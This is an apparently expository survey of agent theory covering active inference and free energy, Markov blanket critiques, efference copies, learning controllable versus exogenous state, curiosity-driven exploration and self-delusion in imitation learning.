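Here p\* is a fixed distribution over the percepts the agent is built to expect, and E averages over the percepts a plan would probably bring. The goal-seeking part, −E[ln p\*(y)], is low when those percepts have high probability under p\*. The information-seeking part subtracts how much the agent expects its beliefs about the hidden state to change. An agent that minimises G therefore explores its surroundings without a separate instruction to do so. In Corva's example, staying at the origin gains 0.38 nats more information than moving away, so the agent moves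 only if the goal-seeking part favours moving by more than that.

An agent that minimises G values information whether or not it can use it. The umbrella robot doesn't need to distinguish "sunny" from "cloudy", but if the two forecasts imply different chances of rain, the agent will accept a somewhat worse outcome to tell them apart.

The information-seeking part can also give too little weight to useful information. In the tiger problem, if one point of payoff is treated as equal to one nat, listening again after two agreeing reports loses 1 point and should gain only about 0.04 nats. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore opens the door, although waiting for a lead of three reports would yield a higher payoff. An agent with an information-seeking part still needs to plan several steps ahead.

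### The dark room

Critics have long objected that an agent that avoids surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would happen in it. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark pointed out in 2012 that surprise depends on the agent's model, and an animal's model includes expectations about being fed, warm and active. A hungry animal in a dark room therefore receives percepts that are very improbable under its model. In the temperature example, an agent in a room that keeps it at 35 degrees has a free energy of 1.5, however quiet the room is.

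This answers the objection, but it gives the built-in expectations the role that preferences have in other theories. The umbrella robot's four scores of 100, 70, 20 and 0 can be converted into expectations by dividing each by 50, taking exponentials and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The robot then "expects" a dry walk without the umbrella with probability 0.53, and the other outcomes with probabilities 0.29, 0.11 and 0.07. The goal-seeking part of G ranks its policies exactly as the scores did. Since any scores over a finite set of outcomes can be converted this way, the reply doesn't rule out any behaviour, and an agent built to expect darkness would still stay in the dark room.

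Calling these numbers expectations is also awkward, because someone with a chronic illness may expect to be in pain tomorrow and still want to avoid it. To represent this, the model needs one distribution for what the person predicts and another, p\*, for what they are trying to bring about. Beliefs and desires are then separate again, with their usual directions of fit, although both are written as probabilities.

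The remaining claim is about where an organism's preferences come from. If evolution built animals to expect the conditions in which their ancestors survived, biologists could try to predict an animal's goals from its way of life. But this would be a hypothesis about animals that doesn't follow from the free energy principle. The principle's supporters often acknowledge how little it implies by itself. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) calls it "(almost) tautological" and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which is no guide to throwing a ball. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) want to use the free energy principle to design artificial agents with goals of their own, and they turn to enactivism to explain where such goals would come from.

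The designer of an artificial agent has to choose p\*, much as the designer of a reinforcement learner chooses a reward. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) argues that the two still differ, because a standard reinforcement learner treats its reward as given and has no principled way to resolve doubts about whether that reward is correct. A probabilistic model can include such doubts. But researchers have also built reinforcement learners that are uncertain about their reward and learn about it from people, so this advantage doesn't depend on free energy.

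### Markov blankets

So far the designer has decided what counts as a sensor or an actuator. Friston's broader proposal is to find them in the physics of the system. It uses the Markov blanket, which Judea Pearl introduced in the 1980s for networks of random variables. A variable's blanket is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes all the rest irrelevant to predicting it. In a causal graph without loops, this set contains the variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

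Friston divides a physical system into four groups of variables:

- External states, such as the temperature of the room.
- Sensory states, which the internal states do not directly influence.
- Active states, which the external states do not directly influence.
- Internal states, such as activity in the brain.

The sensory and active states form the blanket. In a 2013 paper, *Life as we know it*, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of particles that attract and repel one another at short range. After the particles settled into a clump, he recorded which influenced which electrochemically and labelled the eight most densely connected as internal. The blanket formed a shell around these eight, rather like a cell membrane. Friston argued that the internal states of such a system appear to infer what is happening outside, while its active states appear to keep free energy low.

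Bruineberg and colleagues object that the boundary this procedure finds depends on choices the modeller has already made. Friston counted electrochemical influences but ignored the Newtonian forces in the same simulation, and he chose how many particles to call internal. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world, and argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets does not establish that Friston blankets exist.

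Their example is the knee-jerk reflex. Spinal neurons make the leg kick when a doctor's hammer strikes the knee, and commands from the patient's brain can make it kick too. If the brain's command is the internal state and the spinal signal is the active state, the hammer belongs to the blanket because it is another direct cause of the spinal signal. Yet the hammer is part of the patient's surroundings. The same problem arises if the spinal neurons are internal and the kick is active, since somebody else could push the leg. Pearl's rule identifies which variables carry information about one another, but it cannot distinguish a cause inside the agent from one outside it.

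The paper drew 35 commentaries. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), Anil Seth, Tomasz Korbak and Alexander Tschantz reply that there is a continuum between treating blankets as a modelling tool and treating them as real. That may be so, but anyone who uses a blanket to locate an agent's boundary still has to show that the blanket belongs near the real end of that continuum. Bruineberg and colleagues were not persuaded, and their response, *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022), closes by criticising indiscriminate use of both Markov blankets and the free energy principle.

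Even a system with a genuine Markov blanket may not be an agent. Kiverstein and colleagues accept that one can describe a swinging pendulum as inferring the state of another pendulum coupled to it. They call this "mere" active inference, because the pendulum cannot change its relation to its surroundings. They reserve "adaptive" active inference for systems that select actions by expected free energy, such as a simulated bacterium that learns to swim towards food.

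### Problems in the derivation

Other critics examined the mathematics. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that Friston's papers define a blanket in two ways, neither of which implies the other. The first requires that internal and external states not influence each other directly. The second requires that they be statistically independent in the long run once the blanket's present state is known.

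One of their counterexamples has a single variable of each kind, and the only influences between them are those that Friston's scheme allows. With the sensory and active variables held fixed, the internal and external variables still have a correlation of about 0.15. This is because the blanket's earlier states affected both the internal and external variables, and its present state doesn't contain all of that history.

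Later versions of the theory add an assumption that removes certain circulating flows between the groups. Biehl and colleagues show that combining this assumption with the rules about influence leaves the four groups in a chain: external, sensory, active, internal. The sensors can then affect the inside only through the actuators, and the actuators can affect the world only through the sensors, so the labels "sensory" and "active" no longer seem to fit. They also disprove the original lemma meant to connect the system's motion to free energy. Even where the lemma holds, the "belief" assigned to the internal states can be arbitrarily far from the one Bayes' rule gives.

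In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) answered that some of these observations were correct but that none confounded the principle. Newer versions escape the disproof of the lemma by attaching the belief to the most likely internal state for a given blanket state, instead of the actual internal state. But the most likely internal state depends only on the blanket state, so, as Biehl and colleagues had noted, it is unclear what the actual internal state contributes to the belief.

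Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often the theory's conditions hold. They studied noisy linear systems with weak influences between their parts, which are about the simplest systems that can have a loop of perception and action. The conditions held only in a narrow range of cases, which required each part to influence its neighbours exactly as strongly as they influenced it. An organism's effect on its surroundings generally differs from their effect on it, so living things generally don't meet this requirement.

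Aguilera and colleagues also questioned the step from free energy to behaviour. The theory describes how a system moves on average from a given blanket state, and this average is then used to describe how the system's most likely state changes over time. These differ because a system's next move also depends on how it reached its present state. In their approximation, the two descriptions agree only if there is no noise and the agent observes its environment without affecting it, which is a serious problem for a theory meant to explain action as well as perception.

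Supporters have replied to this critique too. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree that a lack of direct influence does not guarantee a blanket. They derive the exact conditions for one and argue that blankets become likely in systems with many parts if each part interacts only with its neighbours. They leave to future work whether realistic models meet these conditions. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts most of the derivations and conjectures that a version of the principle about whole paths through time would avoid the difficulty. Researchers have since developed this idea, and *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) uses it to look for objects in data, though it reports that the strict kind of blanket is rare even in systems with a real boundary.

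These replies defend a narrower claim than Friston's original one. Some systems have blankets, and in some of those the inside tracks the outside, but nobody has shown that every lasting thing with sensors and actuators must behave this way. An engineer who designs an agent to minimise free energy does not need that result, as Biehl and colleagues say, and can judge the agent by how well it performs.

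### Comparisons with other agents

In a review of earlier results, *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reports that active inference often performs about as well as classical algorithms on standard reinforcement-learning benchmarks. Most of these active inference agents need a learned model of the world and explicit planning, which many reinforcement-learning agents do not use.

*AXIOM* (2025) reports a stronger result for an agent of the same name. The paper compares the agent with two reinforcement learners, BBF and DreamerV3, on simple video games that people can master in minutes. Each system had only 10,000 steps to learn a game from the pixels on the screen. AXIOM's average total reward was at least as high as either competitor's in every game, and its model was much smaller. But AXIOM also starts with the assumption that a scene consists of separate objects, and it adds new objects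 to its model as it plays. The paper attributes the agent's speed to this model and the way it learns, so the comparison cannot show how much the free energy objective contributed.

A smaller experiment varies only the objective, though it compares expected free energy with a standard control cost, not with reinforcement learning. *Message passing-based inference in an autoregressive active inference agent* (2025) tests two versions of one agent, which had to steer a simulated robot to a target in a single 1,000-second trial while learning how the robot moved. One version minimised expected free energy, and the other minimised its squared distance from the target plus its squared effort. The free energy version began with very small actions, like the cautious controller described by Klenske and Hennig, but it did not get stuck. Its actions grew as its uncertainty shrank, and it finished closer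 to the target because it had learned a much better model of the robot. This is evidence that an agent benefits from having information as one of its aims. A designer can also give an agent that aim by adding an information bonus to an ordinary reward.

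## How can an agent tell changes it caused from changes it only witnessed?

The controller for the cart on a track sets the force of each push, and its filter uses that force to predict the next sensor reading. Any difference between the predicted and actual readings must come from gusts, sensor noise or a faulty model. In 1950 the physiologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed that nervous systems separate self-caused changes from external ones in much the same way. Learning agents face a harder problem, because they first have to learn which parts of their percepts respond to their commands.

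### The reafference principle

The proposal began with a puzzle about posture, which Powers (2022) recounts in *The Reafference Principle and Control Theory*. Physiologists believed that reflexes keep an animal in its normal posture by correcting any deviation. But then the reflexes should also undo every voluntary change of posture, and they don't. In *Das Reafferenzprinzip*, von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950) therefore asked what happens in the nervous system to a sensory signal that a movement has caused, rather than the usual question of what movement a sensory signal triggers (passage translated in Hoffmann, 2018). They named self-caused signals reafference and signals from changes in the surroundings exafference, although a receptor responds to both in the same way.

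They proposed that the nervous system keeps a copy, now called an efference copy, of each motor command. It uses the copy to predict the command's sensory effect, subtracts the prediction from the incoming signal and attributes the remainder to the world. For example, if the eye turns 10 degrees to the right, a still object should shift 10 degrees to the left relative to the gaze. If the object shifts 12 degrees to the left instead, subtracting the predicted 10 shows that the object itself has moved 2 degrees to the left.

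| Situation | Predicted shift | Measured shift | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye turns 10° right, object still | −10° | −10° | 0° |
| Eye turns 10° right, object moves 2° left | −10° | −12° | −2° |
| Eye still, object moves 2° left | 0° | −2° | −2° |
| Command to turn 10° right, but eye muscle paralysed | −10° | 0° | +10° |

In the last row, the scene should appear to jump to the right although nothing has moved, and people with paralysed eye muscles have reported such jumps. The remainder therefore includes any error in the agent's model of its own body as well as any change in the world. If a tired muscle turned the eye by only 9 degrees, an agent that still predicted −10 would see a stationary object appear to drift by 1 degree.

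### Self-produced touch

Experiments on touch provide evidence that people make predictions of this kind. *Motor imagery involves predicting the sensory consequences of the imagined movement* describes the force-matching task, in which a motor presses a probe against a person's left index finger and the person then tries to reproduce the force with the right hand. They either press a sensor directly above the left finger, which feels like pressing one finger with the other, or move a slider. In both cases, a motor delivers the force to the left finger. People consistently press too hard with the sensor but match the force accurately with the slider, so a given force feels weaker when it seems to come from their own touch.

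The slider shows that using the other hand is not enough to weaken the sensation. But the pressing finger also feels contact, which could mask the feeling in the finger below. *Predictions of bimanual self-touch determine the temporal tuning of somatosensory perception* describes earlier experiments showing that the prediction of contact matters more than the contact itself. When people expected their right hand to touch their left and it unexpectedly missed, a touch on the left hand still felt weaker. The touch did not feel weaker when they deliberately stopped the right hand short.

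For touch, however, the brain may scale the signal down by an amount that depends on the prediction, rather than simply subtract the prediction from it. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability in self-touch* uses this model. Because motor predictions are noisy, the model implies that people should judge self-produced touch less consistently than other touch, and the study's data support this.

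### Controllable and exogenous states

Let c be the part of the world that responds to an agent's actions, and let x be the exogenous part, which evolves by itself. The factored model assumes that

T(c′, x′ | c, x, a) = T(c′ | c, a) T(x′ | x),

where T gives the probability of the next state and the primes mark the next time step. For a robot arm in front of a television, c is the position of the arm and x is the programme. The arm cannot change the programme, and the programme cannot move the arm. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) introduced this model as the exogenous block Markov decision process. "Block" refers to a further assumption, that each percept contains enough information to determine both c and x. The agent has to learn an encoder f, a function that extracts c from a percept and ignores x.

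The controllable part, c, can include things the agent cannot change. For example, an immovable obstacle that blocks the arm belongs to c because it affects where the arm can go. Cartesian frames define "controllable" more strictly, requiring that the agent can make a property true and can also make it false.

### Inferring the action

An inverse model infers an action from the percepts before and after it. Engineers can train an encoder together with an inverse model, so as to maximise

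p(aₜ | f(eₜ), f(eₜ₊₁)),

while limiting how much information f can pass on. If the agent chooses its actions without regard to the television, the programme gives no help in working out what the arm did, so the best use of a limited encoder is to leave the programme out. How well one can infer actions from later percepts is also the basis of empowerment, a measure of an agent's control.

In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) tested this idea on images of two dots, one moved by the actions and the other moving at random. They trained an encoder both to reveal the action and to make its own next output predictable. The encoder produced 64 numbers for each image, but these varied along only two significant directions, which corresponded to the controlled dot's two coordinates. When the actions moved both dots independently, there were four such directions.

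In another test, the images showed a triangle that moved and turned. When the agent's actions controlled the triangle's position but not its rotation, a picture reconstructed from the encoding showed a round blur where the triangle was. When the actions also controlled its rotation, the picture showed a sharp triangle. The encoding therefore depended on what the agent could do, even when the images were the same.

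A one-step inverse model can also lose things the agent does control. Suppose the robot on the ring of six cells can now tell all the cells apart and can step clockwise, step anticlockwise or stay. An encoder could treat opposite cells as the same place, leaving a ring of three. The inverse model would still identify every action perfectly, because the three actions have different effects on a ring of three. But a robot with its charger in cell 0 would confuse that cell with cell 3.

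### Looking several steps ahead

In this example, comparing percepts two steps apart solves the problem. A robot that starts in cell 0 and is in cell 1 after two steps must have first moved clockwise or stayed put. If it is in cell 4, it must have first moved anticlockwise. An encoder that merges cells 1 and 4, which are opposite each other, makes the first action harder to infer.

Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) built a method called AC-State on this principle in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*. It infers the first action taken between two percepts 1 to K steps apart, and looks for the smallest encoder that does this as well as possible. They argue that with unlimited data this encoder recovers exactly the controllable state. The argument requires a finite number of controllable states, actions with predictable effects on them,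 and a route from every state to every other. The agent must also explore widely and choose its actions independently of x. Otherwise x can carry information about the actions, as the patients' ages did in the clinic example.

One test of AC-State used a real robot arm that moved at random among nine positions for six hours. Its camera also recorded a television, flashing lights, nodding toy birds and people walking past. A separate network read the arm's position with 99.83% accuracy from AC-State's encoding and 86.75% accuracy from the encoding of a one-step inverse model. The one-step model had merged the three positions in the middle row, as the theory predicted. Another experiment used images of nine identical mazes, each with a moving figure. AC-State almost perfectly tracked the one figure that the agent's actions controlled and ignored the other eight.

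Lamb and colleagues set K to D, the largest number of steps the agent needs to get from one controllable state to another. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) showed that this can be too few. In one of its examples, an agent at a hub chooses between a long loop, which passes through b and then c, and a short loop, which passes only through d. D is 3. Within three steps of leaving the hub, the agent can be at c only after step 2 and at d only after steps 1 and 3, so the inverse model can predict the agent's first action without distinguishing c from d. After four steps it can't, because an agent at c must have taken the short loop first and an agent at d must have taken the long one. The paper proves that 2D² + D steps are enough whenever any finite number is.

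Sometimes no number of steps is enough. If both loops from the hub take three steps, the agent is back at the hub after step 3 whichever loop it chose, and that choice has no further effect. The inverse model then needs to know which loop the agent is on, but not how far along it is. Levine and colleagues fix this by also training the encoder so that its next output can be predicted from its current output and the action. An encoding that records only that the agent is on the left loop isn't enough to predict whether the hub comes next, so the encoder has to distinguish the positions along the loop.

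This combination provably recovers the controllable state in all cases that meet the proof's assumptions. In a maze with periodic dynamics, it succeeded in 19 of 20 training runs, compared with 1 of 20 for AC-State. Such failures are edge cases, however, since D steps should suffice if the agent can stay put in even one state.

### The noisy television

The same distinction matters for curiosity-driven agents, which explore without being told what to look for. A simple design rewards an agent for reaching percepts that it predicts badly. Familiar places then stop yielding reward, so the agent moves on. But a television that shows random noise never becomes predictable, so the agent can collect reward indefinitely by staying in front of it.

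*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) makes the same point with leaves moving in a breeze. Its agent predicts the output of an encoder rather than pixels. The encoder is trained with an inverse model, which infers the agent's action from the observations before and after it. The leaves' motion doesn't help with that inference, so the encoder can ignore it, and the agent gets no reward for it.

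Training an encoder to infer the agent's actions doesn't filter out random changes that the agent itself causes. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. To infer that action, an encoder has to represent the screen. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The agent causes each change of picture but can't learn to predict the next one, so knowing which changes it causes doesn't tell it which are worth studying.

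An older remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward an agent for improving its predictions instead of for making prediction errors. Random noise then earns no lasting reward, because the agent's predictions of it don't keep improving. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares the two rewards in a grid world where half the cells show a fixed pattern and half show a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps, the average prediction error on the fixed patterns was 2.9 for the agent rewarded for improvement and 7.1 for the agent rewarded for error, which is about as high as the unavoidable error on the random patterns.

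### Actions from unlabelled video

All these methods rely on a record of the agent's commands, which serves as the efference copy, but most video has no such record. Latent-action models are designed to reconstruct one so that robots can learn from the vast amount of video online. An inverse model compares two successive frames and produces a short code z, the latent action. A forward model then predicts the second frame from the first frame and z. Because z is too small to hold a whole picture, engineers hope it will hold only what changed, and that the agent caused most of the change. They then train a policy to choose latent actions, and use a small set of labelled examples to translate these into motor commands.

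We can reasonably hope that a latent action model will pick out a robot arm's actions when the arm is in front of a plain wall. When other things move too, nothing in the training identifies which changes the agent caused. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses a linear version of the model and finds that it behaves like principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. If the background varies more than the agent does, the model's latent action, z, describes the background.

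Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* that, for linear models, when exogenous changes affect every part of the observation, the best-fitting z always contains information about them. The forward model has to draw the next background as well as the robot's next position, and z is its only source of information about anything new. They also tested a nonlinear model on robot videos with two versions each, in which different robots made the same movements. The inverse model received the first frame from one version and the second frame from the other. Starting from the first robot, the forward model drew something resembling the second, so z had carried the robot's appearance as well as its movement.

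Moving backgrounds also harm the policies built on these codes. In *Segment to Focus*, Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026) used simulated bodies that hop, run or walk, and added background videos, camera movement and changing colours. The table gives average scores over four tasks, on a scale where the expert that supplied the videos scores 1. LAPO is a widely used latent-action model. MaskLAM, the modified version of LAPO that Fechner, Adnan and colleagues built, evaluates predictions only on the agent's pixels.

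| Method | Without distractors | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| MaskLAM, with exact outlines of the agent | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Model trained with some true action labels | 0.61 | 0.57 |

In an earlier study, *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) also found that labels helped. Using true actions for 2.5% of the data while learning the codes raised later performance about fourfold. Engineers already need some labels to translate codes into commands, so this requires no extra labels. Even then, Nikulin and colleagues could reconstruct the background videos from the model's encodings, but not from those of a multi-step inverse model trained only to infer true actions. Unlike the inverse model, theirs has to predict the next frame's encoding.

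Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, reduced the problem without action labels or outlines. They compressed each frame into a small summary, and trained the summaries so that each could be matched to its own frame among others from nearby moments in the same video. The robot's pose changes between these frames, so it helps with the matching, while the background and the robot's colours look much the same throughout and help little. To measure the effect, the team froze the motion of either the background or the agent and recorded how much z changed. The background accounted for 76% of the combined change in LAPO, 40% in Nikulin and colleagues' improved model and 9% in Xie, Feng and colleagues' model.

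On six sets of real robot videos, the method also recovered the movements of the robot's hand more accurately than the model it started from, but less accurately than a model trained with true actions. Wrist rotation and gripper commands remained difficult to recover. The method also assumes that the agent's pose changes more distinctively than anything else from one moment to the next. This assumption could easily fail on a busy street.

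Ordinary video may have no single agent to identify. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) took the latent action from a video of a man walking and applied it to a video of two people. Only the person closest to where the man had been in the picture began to move. The model could also transfer a man's movement to a flying ball. Its latent actions describe movement at a place in the camera's view, regardless of who or what is there. This may be useful for generating video, but a robot would still need to learn which of those movements it can produce.

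### Uncontrollable things that matter

An agent may still need x even after separating it perfectly from c. The umbrella robot's actions change where the umbrella is, but not the weather or the forecast. An encoder that kept only the controllable part would drop the forecast, and the robot's average score would fall from 77 to 70, the best it can do without a forecast. Lamb and colleagues state that discarding x is safe if the reward does not depend on it.

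The factored model itself fails if the state includes whether the robot gets wet. Wetness depends on both the umbrella and the rain, so rain now affects something the robot also affects, and rain has to move from x to c. An encoder trained to infer actions could still drop rain, because it can infer whether the robot took the umbrella without information about the weather. AC-State's guarantee does not apply here, because it assumes that the controllable part changes predictably, and rain does not.

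*Curiosity-driven Exploration* divides what an agent perceives into things it controls, things it cannot control but that affect it (such as a vehicle with another driver), and things it neither controls nor is affected by (such as moving leaves). It argues that good features should represent the first two. But its encoder is trained to infer the agent's actions, and a robot crossing a road can infer its own steps from the pavement alone, so this training does not require the encoder to represent an approaching car.

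Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder may discard information that later tasks need, though they consider this desirable. Training the encoder to predict reward as well would make it keep the forecast. Reward alone is not enough, however. Levine and colleagues point out that encoders trained on reward can miss controllable features that had no effect on the reward during training. A designer who doesn't know the agent's future tasks can't be sure which parts of x the agent will need.

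## What goes wrong when an agent treats its own actions as observations?

An agent can draw wrong conclusions from its own actions even if it records them perfectly. The risk is greatest for agents that learn by imitation, because the people they copy often know things that the agent doesn't. A person's actions are therefore evidence about those things, and the agent may mistakenly treat its own actions as the same evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error self-delusion. Ortega and Daniel Braun first described it in 2010.

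### The prize-or-frog problem

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model learns from many records of the expert's choices and their outcomes, but no record gives the prize's location before the choice. Let θ be the box with the prize, and let a be the box that someone opens.

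The model works well as a predictor of the expert. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, the prize must be there:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

Now suppose the model plays the game itself. It has learned that the expert opens each box half the time, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it updates on its own pick as it would on the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. It would have been just as certain about box 2 had it picked that one, and in either case it will find a frog half the time.

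Treating the pick as an intervention removes the factor for how the expert chooses, and the belief stays where it was:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = ½

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = ½

Everything the model learned about the expert is true, so more records of the expert would not help. The mistake is to apply a formula for the expert's informed choice to the model's own uninformed one. If the prize's location influenced the model's pick by some hidden route, as damp air influenced the umbrella robot's gripper, the pick would be evidence of where the prize is.

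The records alone cannot show which calculation is right. If a host waited until the player had chosen a box and then put the prize in it, the records would look the same, with a prize in every chosen box, but the model would now be right to predict a prize in whichever box it opened. As Ortega and colleagues point out, one has to know whether the prize's location was set before or after the choice.

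### Longer sequences

In a longer task, the agent should draw its next action from

P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁ … aₜ), o₁ … oₜ),

where o₁ … oₜ are its observations so far. If the hidden state θ stays fixed throughout, the two ways of using the history give these beliefs, apart from a constant:

- Conditioning on past actions: P(θ) × the product over past steps of P(aᵢ | θ) P(oᵢ | θ, aᵢ)
- Intervening on past actions: P(θ) × the product over past steps of P(oᵢ | θ, aᵢ)

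An agent that treats its actions as interventions learns only from their results. Ortega and colleagues tried both rules on a row of five slot machines, called arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model doesn't know which is best. After one pull, its belief that the arm it pulled is the best one is as follows.

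| Belief that the pulled arm is best | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After a pull that pays nothing | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| After a pull that pays out | 0.82 | 0.43 |

A model that conditions on its own actions becomes more confident in an arm after pulling it and failing. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, so each pull multiplies that arm's odds against any other by 6. A failure divides the odds by only 3, so each failed pull doubles them. Even an unbroken run of failures would strengthen the model's belief in a bad arm.

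In three sample runs of 20 pulls, the conditioning model settled on the wrong arm twice. In one of those two runs, it pulled arm 3 nineteen times, received five payouts and never tried arm 1, which was the best. The intervening model was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three of its runs.

The outcome depends on which kind of evidence is stronger. If the payouts identified the best arm 95% of the time, each failure would divide the odds by 19, and the conditioning model would usually recover. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) varied the reliability of both the expert and the feedback in a similar problem. The intervening learner matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The conditioning learner matched the expert at some settings, but at others it chose an arm at random, kept repeating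 it, and was still right only one time in five after 2,000 pulls. A slight change in either reliability could make it fail where it had succeeded, so the problem is hard to anticipate.

The intervening rule turns out to be a familiar method. The probability it gives to an action is an average of what the expert would do under each hypothesis, weighted by the current belief:

P(a) = Σ P(a | θ) P(θ), summed over θ.

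The agent can get the same result by drawing one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and then acting as the expert would if that hypothesis were true. This is Thompson sampling. Researchers often adopt it simply because it works well, but here it follows from imitating the expert correctly. After a failure on arm 3, for example, the agent draws "arm 3 is best" only 8% of the time and each of the other hypotheses 23% of the time, so it soon tries other arms. Under broad conditions its behaviour converges to the expert's. It may not converge as quickly as possible because, unlike a dual controller, it never pulls an arm just to gain information.

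### Asking for a result

Engineers sometimes turn a predictive model into an agent by training it on records that include the final score, then having it generate the actions likely to appear in a record with a high score. Ortega and colleagues argue that this can cause the same error. The high score is a goal someone chose, but the model treats it as an observed outcome, and so as evidence about hidden facts.

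Suppose the umbrella robot learns from records of robots that sometimes ignored the forecast, and its designer asks for a score of 100. Only a dry walk without the umbrella earns 100, so every record with that score shows a robot leaving its umbrella at home. The robot therefore leaves its umbrella at home even when the forecast is "rainy". Asking for 100 doesn't change the weather, so the chance of rain is still 72%, and leaving the umbrella earns 28 points on average, compared with 56 for taking it.

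A model can also be wrong about its own future actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart, because few of those who started with a diamond then chose two more. So a model that learned from these players and is asked to win starts with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would choose two more diamonds and win if it started with a diamond.

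Retraining the model on its own winning games corrects this. The chance that it starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5 with further rounds. Douglas and colleagues prove that for finite tasks with a win-or-lose result, repeating this leads to an optimal policy if the initial model gives every action a nonzero probability.

### When the error disappears, and what it takes to remove it

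Self-delusion requires a hidden common cause, something missing from the model's history that influenced the demonstrator's actions and also affects what happens next. If the model's history includes the prize's location, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. They also nearly agree when observations soon reveal the hidden fact. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, add that the error is largest when the expert acts consistently but the outcomes are noisy, since most of the apparent evidence then comes from the actions. Standard controllers and reinforcement learners avoid the problem because their models assign no probabilities to their own actions and so infer nothing from them.

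With a full causal model, the cure is to drop the factor P(aᵢ | θ) for each action the agent chose itself. But a neural network that has learned to predict the next symbol from the history has no separate factor to drop. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose a different way of training it, which they call counterfactual teaching:

1. The model predicts what the expert would do next.
2. It draws an action of its own from this prediction and carries it out.
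3. The expert, who can see the hidden state, reveals what it would have done.
4. Training adjusts the model's prediction towards the expert's answer, but the model's own action stays in the history.

The histories in this training contain actions the model chose without knowing the hidden state, so the model learns that its actions carry no information about that state. Ordinary training on what actually happened is enough for observations. In the box game, the model's picks win half the time, and it learns to expect that.

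This method needs an expert who is available during training, and recordings of an expert aren't enough. If the expert opened box 1 in a recording and the model opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. The model could use the continuation from another recording in which the expert opened box 2, but in that recording the prize was in box 2, not box 1.

In 2021 Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem. Vuorio and colleagues later proved it possible under strong assumptions. The hidden state must stay fixed within each recording, and there must be infinitely many recordings, each covering every combination of situation and action infinitely often. The imitator can then learn how the world behaved in each recording and compare that with how it is behaving now, without using the expert's choices as evidence. Their practical method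 relaxes these assumptions by letting the imitator explore and learn from the results how the hidden state affects what happens.

Training a model on its own results can also help, as Douglas and colleagues showed with a simulated padlock. The padlock has 15 switches. The correct positions of the first ten never change, while those of the last five are random in each game and known only to the expert. The expert always opens the lock, so a small model trained on the expert's games learned to predict success once it had set the last switches. The researchers then trained the model further on its own games, with the failures marked as failures. The error in its predictions of success, by one measure, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of games it solved hardly changed, from 16% to 17%, because it still had no information about the last five positions. A model trained from scratch on random moves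 solved fewer than 0.1% of games, so the expert's games were useful even though they caused the delusion.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Engineers saw similar problems in real machines before this theory existed. From at least 2006, teams that trained driving systems on human demonstrations reported that a system with access to its recent past tended to repeat whatever it had just done. For example, once it started to brake, it kept braking.

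de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explained such failures with an example of two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees only the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Because braking lasts for some time, the light is an excellent predictor of braking in the next moment, and the first network learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recordings well but drives badly, since the light never comes on until something else has made the car brake. The network has mistaken an effect of braking for its cause.

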